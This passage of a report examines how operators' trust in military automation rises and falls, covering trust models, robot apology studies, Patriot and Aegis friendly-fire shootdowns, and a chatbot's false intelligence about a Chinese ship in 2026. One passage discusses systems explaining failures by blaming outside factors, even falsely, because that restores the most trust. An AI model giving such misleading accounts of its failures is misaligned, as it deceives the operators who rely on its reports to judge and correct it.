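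False alarms do not always make people slower to respond to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, of which 45 percent were false. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not respond to, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or responding late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They could see and judge the traffic without the alarm, unlike a gunner who cannot see a drone in the dark.

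Madhavan and colleagues also found that misses and false alarms on easy images had similar effects on trust, so the kind of error may matter less when it is obvious.

Adjusting a detector to reduce false alarms can therefore increase the number of misses. If nobody discovers them, the gunner, who now hears fewer useless alarms, will trust the detector more even though it provides less protection.

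### How distrust spreads

An operator who has just seen target recognition fail may also begin to doubt the navigation display beside it. Keller and Rice (2010) tested this in a simulated flight task with gauges that had separate automated aids. When one aid was perfect and another was unreliable, participants treated the perfect aid much like the unreliable one. They responded to the aids as a single system, which Keller and Rice call system-wide trust. The aids were similar and sat close together, so the effect could be weaker between systems as different as an autopilot and a language model that summarises intercepts.

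Modern targeting software may help distrust spread this way by showing everything on one screen. If a strike recommendation is wrong, the user may be unable to tell whether the image model, the database or the ranking software caused the error, so the easiest response is to distrust the whole platform.

Distrusting other components after one fails is sensible if they share the cause of the failure. If a wrong position from the satellite navigation receiver misplaced a target on the map, an operator should doubt everything else on the map that uses the same receiver. But if a shadow caused an error in the image model, the drone's fuel gauge is no less reliable than before. Operators can tell these cases apart only if somebody tells them what failed and which other functions depend on it.

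Distrust also passes between people. In *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of teams with several people and robots, each person updates their trust in a robot by comparing a teammate's reported trust with their own previous trust. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and that a single number can express it. Both assumptions are doubtful in a military unit. A junior operator may not admit to distrusting a system that the commander has praised, and a colleague who hears "I trust it at about 60 percent" does not learn which function to avoid.

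### A simple model of trust

Researchers can express much of this in a short formula. Let *a* stand for good experience with a system and *b* for bad experience. Trust is then

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Each success adds 1 to *a*. Each failure adds a larger number to *b*, because failures usually affect trust more than successes do. Suppose a failure adds 5 and an operator starts with *a* = *b* = 1, which means neither trust nor distrust.

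| Experience so far | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 21 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Then one failure | 21 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Then 20 more successes | 41 | 6 | 0.87 |
| 105 successes after the failure | 126 | 6 | 0.95 |

After the failure, it takes 105 more successes to restore the trust that the first 20 built. Trust returns to its old level only when the ratio of *a* to *b* does. The failure raised *b* from 1 to 6, so *a* must also grow sixfold, from 21 to 126. A system that is right 95 percent of the time would have only about a half-percent chance of getting through 105 cases without another error.

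In this model, a failure causes a larger immediate drop in trust when it comes early. After five successes, the same failure would cut trust from 0.86 to 0.50, while after a hundred, trust would fall only from 0.99 to 0.94. However, the operator would then need 505 more successes to return to 0.99.

In the long run, trust settles at a level that depends on how reliable the system is and how heavily the operator weighs its failures. If a failure counts five times as much as a success, trust in a system that is right 95 percent of the time settles at 0.79. The system would have to be right 99 percent of the time for trust to settle at 0.95. If trust should match reliability, an operator who weighs failures this heavily will end up trusting an imperfect system too little, and more experience with it won't correct this.

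Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a model of this form. They treat trust as a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each value between 0 and 1 is and has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). For each person, they estimate the starting values of *a* and *b* and the weights of a success and a failure. *TIP* extends this model to teams.

Guo and Yang tested a model that predicts a person's trust on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones and checked their images for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, the model used data from the other 38, the person's first 10 reports and every tenth report after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and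 0.139 for two older models adapted to use the same information. For most people, a failure affected trust more than a success did.

That is a good fit, but it partly depended on frequent trust reports from participants. With a report only every 25 trials, the model's error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang also did not compare the model with the simplest prediction, that trust stays at the person's last reported level. That prediction might have done fairly well, since most participants' trust stabilized after the early trials.

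The model also failed for some people. Those whom Guo and Yang call oscillators reported trust that rose and fell without closely following the drones' performance. Those they call disbelievers reported constantly low trust. Four participants almost always reported very little trust, whatever the drones did. A commander who applied the average curve to a whole unit would be wrong about these people, and more successful missions might not raise the disbelievers' trust.

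The formula itself has other weaknesses. It counts successes and failures but ignores their order, so a failure in the first trial affects final trust as much as a failure in the last. It cannot represent a lasting first impression or an old failure that people gradually forget. Guo and Yang acknowledge that it also assumes that the system's ability stays constant, that every result is clearly a success or a failure, and that the result is known at once. Targeting software breaks all three assumptions because developers retrain it, a strike can hit its target and also kill bystanders, and it may take months to learn who was in the building.

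Some rival models relax part of this. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models each change in trust as depending on what happened, plus random variation. In its example, a robot clears a table, and the effect on trust can differ for each combination of object and outcome, so an event involving a wine glass can matter more than one involving a plastic bottle. A military version could give a missed truck and a mislabelled ambulance different weights, but someone would have to estimate those weights from real operators.

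### Apologies, explanations and promises

These counts leave out anything the system or its makers say after a failure. Many experiments have tested whether such messages help restore trust, usually with a robot that makes a scripted mistake and then plays a prepared statement. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan that pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Repair messages raised trust compared with no message, and apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

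Repeated failures make trust even harder to repair. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these fully restored its perceived trustworthiness, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that 90 percent of participants were willing to give a robot another try after one failure, but 63 percent were after a second. The robot's apology restored much of their opinion of how it communicated but less of their belief in its competence. Participants aged 18 to 24, an age group that includes many junior soldiers, reacted strongly to both success and failure and soon lost the trust that the apology had restored.

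A promise can damage trust further if the system fails again. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, a promise followed by another failure reduced trust more than a general apology did. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites another experiment in which a broken promise was worse than no response. A contractor who tells a unit that an update has fixed the problem is making the same kind of promise, and usually cannot guarantee that the unit will not see the next error as the same problem.

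How a failure is explained also affects how much trust is restored. In an experiment partly funded by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, Kox (2025) compared failures that a partner explained as an error with failures it explained as a deliberate choice. Explaining the failure as an error repaired people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice repaired only their belief in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners, which counts against the idea that people always forgive machines less. If a drone leaves its assigned route, telling operators that "the navigation failed" may therefore repair more trust than telling them that "the software judged this route better for the mission", even if the second explanation is true.

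*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors repaired the most trust and admitting a failure of integrity repaired the least. If developers choose explanations by how much trust they restore, they will have a reason to blame outside factors even when those factors did not cause the failure.

Studies have produced conflicting results on when a system should try to repair trust. In a simulated emergency evacuation, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) found that a robot's attempt to repair trust failed immediately after its mistake but worked when the robot waited until it next asked people to follow it. By contrast, *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people built Lego cars with instructions from a language model, found that early repair tended to work better,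 but that admitting mistakes helped whatever the timing. Admitting a mistake has few consequences in a Lego task because the builder can take the car apart.

Differences like these are common. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a 2022 review which found that the effects of trust repair between people and robots were inconsistent. The studies vary in the robot, the type of failure and the stakes for people, so an armed force has little basis for choosing one wording over another.

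Making up for a failure may restore trust better than words do. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, and found compensation the most effective. Compensation has no obvious equivalent after a failed strike. The closest substitute is to let operators watch the corrected software handle the kind of case it failed on. Few experiments have tested this. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one message tells participants that a smudged camera caused the failure and that a staff member has cleaned the lens, but they cannot verify the cleaning.

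### Restoring trust without restoring good judgement

Nearly all of these experiments count a rise in reported trust as a success, but operators who report more trust may not use the system more. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who managed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Neither the aviators' general trust in technology nor their trust in this automation after each trial predicted how much they used it. The automation was right 70 percent of the time in some trials and 90 percent in others, but this difference did not predict use either.

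Aviators' use of automation did depend on the task and their workload. They handed over tracking and fuel management more often than radio communications, and they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. With so few participants and trials of about five minutes, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. Still, *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* also found that reductions in reported trust did not consistently change how much people relied on AI recommendations.

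Even when behaviour follows trust, the change can be for the worse. In the example of the thousand tracked objects, the suspicious reviewer approved 11 hostile objects and 10 harmless ones. If an apology led that reviewer to approve everything, the totals would rise to 18 hostile objects and 49 harmless ones. A questionnaire would show that trust had fully recovered, but the unit would attack almost five times as many harmless objects. The explanation that Dzindolet and colleagues gave their students carried the same risk, because it increased reliance on aids whether or not they were reliable.

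A useful repair would lead operators to accept more of the system's correct output without accepting more of its wrong output. To measure that, researchers have to use cases where they know the right answer and record how often operators accept each kind of output before the failure and after the repair.

### When trust should fall

How much trust an operator should lose after a failure depends on how reliable they had reason to expect the system to be. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error in 21 cases is about 66 percent, so the operator learns almost nothing new from a single error. If the developer claimed 99.9 percent, the chance would be about 2 percent, so a single error gives the operator good reason to doubt the claim.

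The formula gives a similar benchmark. If an operator counted a failure the same as a success, their trust would fall from 0.95 to 0.91 after the first failure, and 21 further successes would restore it. A weight of five looks excessive by comparison. A failure can do far more harm than a success does good. This is a reason to demand more evidence before a strike, whatever the system's error rate, but it does not justify the heavier weight, because it does not make the next error more likely. An operator who lets the harm from a mistake change their estimate of the error rate may also reject the system's advice when a mistake would do little harm.

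A sharp loss of trust after one error can be reasonable because errors in learned models tend to come in groups. If the software mistakes a truck full of irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher at dusk, it will probably mislabel similar trucks too. That one error can be evidence about hundreds of future cases, so operators should trust the software's labels at dusk much less, though their trust in its labels of tanks at noon should hardly change.

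A software update complicates this, because past successes and failures belong to the old version. Operators who trust the new version as they did the old one are relying on results it did not produce, and those who distrust it because of the old failure may be rejecting a system that works. If the old version mislabelled 5 percent of trucks at dusk, the new one would have to label 59 different trucks correctly in a row before operators could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was lower. These trucks would have to resemble those near the front, and some should be carrying pipes.

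## What went wrong when automated air defences helped shoot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

Between 1988 and 2024, US air defence crews using Patriot or Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner, a British Tornado and two US Navy F/A-18s, and official inquiries examined all four cases. The automation was rule-based, and no published account reports machine learning in any of the decisions to fire. In each case, the crew could not see the aircraft and had minutes or less to assess the system's information about it.

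### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, a US Army Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

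The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an IFF challenge. Its criteria were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles sold around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

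The Tornado's missing IFF reply helped the computer classify the jet as a missile. IFF was also the crew's main check on that classification. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. This was a common-cause failure, because a single fault contributed to the misclassification and disabled the check on it.

The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had silenced the whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The planners who set the Tornados' route home had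 not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

### A false missile and a real F/A-18

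After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired again. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

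In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the software was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

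The standby rule kept a human decision in the sequence, but that decision had become an order to make the batteries ready rather than an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

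Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The two friendly aircraft therefore made up 18 percent of 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The rate was high partly because coalition aircraft were in the air constantly and Iraqi missiles were few, so even a small chance of misclassifying each friendly aircraft could account for a large share of the shots.

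### What changed after 2003

Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system built to fight the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and tracks are easier to misidentify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each engagement, so crews switched it on. Hawley argues that the Army's satisfaction with the results led to "unwarranted trust in, and reliance on," this mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

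He had warned against this in a 1992 working paper, and the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience. His account deserves some caution because it partly vindicates him, but others reached similar conclusions. In 2005, a Pentagon advisory panel found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that its combat identification performed poorly, and that the force could not combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors, SpaceNews reported. The panel called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

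After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. The disuse was ordered, regardless of what the crews thought of the system. The rule did no visible harm because no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

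Many people could die if an enemy missile got through. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that a timing error in the software grew as the system ran continuously for a long time, until it could no longer track missiles precisely. The Scud strike killed more than nine times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

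The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong. It increased oversight of engagement decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught crews how to question a track's classification. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported that similar mistakes continued in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. The British officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to warn its crew of any IFF failure.

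Evidence about pilots' confidence is mostly anecdotal. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot attacked the Patriot site with a missile, injuring nobody. The pilot may have mistaken the radar for an enemy one, so the episode does not prove distrust of Patriot. But Ding reports that pilots feared flying in Patriot-covered airspace because the radars locked on to them so often. It is unknown how much the later restrictions reassured them.

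### Accurate data and a false report on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

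The ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. According to Ding, the Navy's investigation, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis gave the crew accurate data. The crew still had to identify the aircraft, because a correct altitude is a clue to what an aircraft is doing but does not identify it. Some later accounts go further than the report and claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner.

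The reason for the false report of a descent is disputed. The official explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously ignore or misread whatever does not fit. Later studies gave more weight to information overload and awkward displays. Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. They may also have misread the aircraft's decreasing distance as its altitude.

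They may instead have received the altitude of a different aircraft. A reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a US military officer, suggests that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, a number that another ship had entered. It then matched 4474 to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have learned, correctly, that it was descending.

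These explanations imply different problems with trust. If the crew saw the right altitude but believed what they expected instead, they relied on the machine too little. If they were reading another aircraft's altitude because the track number had changed without their knowledge, they were relying on the machine's output. Telling crews to believe their displays would help only in the first case. Ding treats the change of track number only as a possibility, so Iran Air 655 is uncertain evidence that people reject correct machine output.

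### USS Gettysburg and the missing friendly signal

Early on 22 December 2024, aircraft from the carrier Harry S. Truman were returning from an operation against Houthi forces in Yemen, who had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which coordinated the carrier group's air defence, mistook two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets for missiles and fired at both. One crew ejected before the missile destroyed their jet. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

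Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, but its systems for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sometimes showed stale information or failed to match replies to the right tracks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on watch did not know IFF was not working. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system showed the jets as "unknown".

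A missing IFF reply can mean an enemy or a fault, and the odds of each depend on how well the equipment is working. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 tracks approaching a ship are hostile, and none of those 5 sends a friendly reply. If IFF normally fails to register 1 percent of friendly aircraft, about 10 friendly tracks will lack a reply, and one in three tracks without a reply will be hostile. If a fault raises the failure rate to 30 percent, about 299 friendly tracks will lack a reply, and only about one in 60 tracks without a reply will be hostile. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that does not know about the fault will greatly overestimate the danger.

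Other sources of information were weak that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan the mission. After a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

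Investigators held the ship's captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", though they also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had relieved the captain in January 2025. Officers told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The aircrews had lost confidence in the Navy as much as in the equipment. They were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat, and accounts of the ejection appeared on social media. The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell how investigators divided the blame between software and crew.

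### Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). That phrase could mean a missile battery or a fighter.

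Unnamed sources suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the US F-15Es, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), one official said that a single F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles, and another said that this happened soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) noted that, if circulating footage of the incident is genuine, the aircraft were probably close enough for the pilot to identify them by eye. It is unclear whether the F-15Es were sending IFF signals.

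New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented the losses as a warning about AI and named a Patriot battery as the likely cause. It offered no evidence that AI was involved, and its Patriot theory contradicts the sources who blamed a fighter jet. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the losses as friendly fire without giving a cause.

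A US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". This could describe a pilot's mistake, a software fault or both, so the incident, like the other one in 2026, cannot yet count as evidence about automation.

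### How well the explanations fit

The table sets out what the automation and the people did in each case.

| Shootdown | What the automation did | What people did | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified a jet as a missile | Accepted the classification | Exactly why the jet's IFF failed |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tracked a missile that did not exist, then fired | Made the launchers ready | Whether the director knew the batteries were in automatic mode |
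| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Gave accurate altitudes, but may have changed the track number | Reported a descent and fired | Why they reported a descent |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Failed to mark friendly jets as friendly | Took them for missiles and fired | Conclusions that the Navy blacked out |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Who fired, and why |

Inquiries into naval shootdowns have tended to blame operator error, and people on both ships did make mistakes. But operator error explains the Tornado shootdown poorly, because the crew that fired followed their rules and training. Even in the Gettysburg case, the captain's bad decision does not explain why people on watch were unaware of a fault that had recurred for weeks.

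Over-trust fits Patriot better, though more clearly for the Army than for the crews. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado could have checked very little, because it had about one minute, no wider air picture and an IFF check that seemed to confirm the computer's classification. The Army taught crews to trust the system and gave them little practice with false alarms, which is stronger evidence of over-trust. On Gettysburg, the misplaced trust was in the safeguards, and investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. On Vincennes, over-trust explains little unless the crew were reading the wrong track.

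Poor interfaces probably contributed most to the Vincennes shootdown, where the crew had to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 involved a related problem, because the same order could either prepare a launcher or fire it, depending on a setting the tactical director was not thinking about. A better display would have helped less in the Tornado case, because the battery had little other information to display.

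Another explanation is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". It holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory closely. Interference created a false missile track, a safety rule turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and the interceptor hit a real aircraft. The theory fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in training.

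### Did the designers listen to users?

Ding argues that such known faults persist because of how armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor builds to them, and operators try the product only near the end, when redesign is slow and expensive. This can leave confusing displays in place, hide dangers that users would have noticed, and keep known faults from being repaired.

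His best evidence comes from Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Jaffe recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements was a single meeting that lasted a few hours. Government auditors later found that crews in Aegis tests could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of simulated threats. The Fogarty report mentions the captain of Vincennes more than 70 times but does not mention RCA.

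Something similar happened after the Gettysburg shootdown. The short public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the faults in IFF and Link 16, although Navy officers discussed the IFF software with reporters on the same day. But the later repairs suggest that the software could still be fixed after delivery, and the Navy may not have made this a priority until it lost a jet.

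Ding's argument is better at explaining how crews end up with dangerous designs than why a particular crew fired. More feedback from users would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or delivered the battery's missing radios. In his contrasting case, the developers of flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul used feedback from users to fix a breakdown within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that the consequences of failure were different, since a mistake might have left an aircraft without fuel support but would not have launched a missile. He studied three accidents and one success, all American. His cases include no waterfall-built systems that stayed safe, so they can't show how much the method raises the risk.

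### Army and Navy practice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's comparison for CSET describes the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. The Tornado inquiry and Hawley's work support their description of the Army.

The Navy's record is more mixed. If the official explanation of Vincennes is right, the crew trusted their own expectations over accurate data, which is the typical danger of a bias towards human judgement. The Gettysburg shootdown, which happened shortly after the comparison was published in 2024, shows that a Navy crew can also trust its equipment too much.

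The Navy still seems to have made fewer such mistakes for the amount of fighting it did. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis tried to attack its forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident. The aircraft Gettysburg hit is the only friendly one known to have been shot down in that campaign, whereas two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. The comparison is rough because the Navy figure counts attempted attacks rather than engagements. Navy ships also usually share a network with the aircraft they protect, while the battery that shot down the Tornado was largely cut off. A Navy crew in that battery, with the same minute to decide and the same missing IFF reply, might well have fired too.

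## What happened when AI-assisted intelligence and targeting rested on false information?

The air defence crews had minutes or less to check what their screens showed. Intelligence and targeting staff usually have longer, and someone in their organisation can often find the information to correct a mistake. In 2026, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship nearly led US forces to board it, and US missiles hit a school in Iran that a military database still listed as part of a naval base. Earlier, in Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved strikes on people a program had marked as militants, knowing that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong.

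Neither the US nor the Israeli military has published a full inquiry into any of these cases, so most of the details come from unnamed officials. One way to judge AI's role is to ask whether a better model, better data or different orders would have prevented the harm.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts how an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information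 with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

CNN's sources were all anonymous, and some details have more support than others. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying.

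The table lists the reported events alongside the checks that could have stopped the error. The checks are inferred, because the sources described what went wrong but not what each person looked at.

| Step | Possible check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identifies the cargo | Analyst compares the answer with the manifest and intercepts | Analyst put the wrong answer in a report |
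| AI formats the finding | Report states that a chatbot identified the cargo | Officials discovered the use of AI only later |
| Report circulates | A reader asks for a second source | Military began planning an interception |
| Forces prepare to board | Officials reopen the underlying intelligence | They did so just before the operation and stopped it |

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, even if it changed none of the facts. Readers know that an answer in a chat window came from a chatbot, but when the same answer is in the usual format, they will probably assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. Older software could also drop a claim's source, but a language model can make the claim look carefully analyzed in a few seconds.

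Someone caught the error by going back to the source material. It is unclear why they did so at that moment. Boarding a Chinese ship could start a conflict with China, and that risk may have prompted a last check. If so, the same check might not happen when a false report leads only to a drone flight or a new name on a watch list. Journalists are also less likely to hear about errors with small consequences, so one publicised near miss is weak evidence of how often analysts circulate false reports of this kind.

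According to CNN's account, the AI failed by giving a wrong answer about the cargo. A correct answer would have prevented the episode. But the organisation also had not ensured that AI output was verified. Schuler notes CNN's finding that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. A better model would make such errors rarer, but a rule requiring every report to identify AI-generated claims could have exposed this one whichever model the analyst used.

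The mission was cancelled, wasting some flights and preparation. No public evidence shows how the episode affected the analyst's trust in chatbots or whether the command changed its rules.

### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports that three missiles hit the wider compound.

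Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Earlier figures were higher. In March, the New York Times (2026) quoted Iranian officials as saying at least 175 people had died, and in June the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) put the figure at more than 165.

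The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that between 2013 and 2016 workers fenced it off from the base. They also removed nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school was one of more than 30 set up for children of families closely tied to the Guard or other state institutions. Those ties did not make the children or their school lawful targets.

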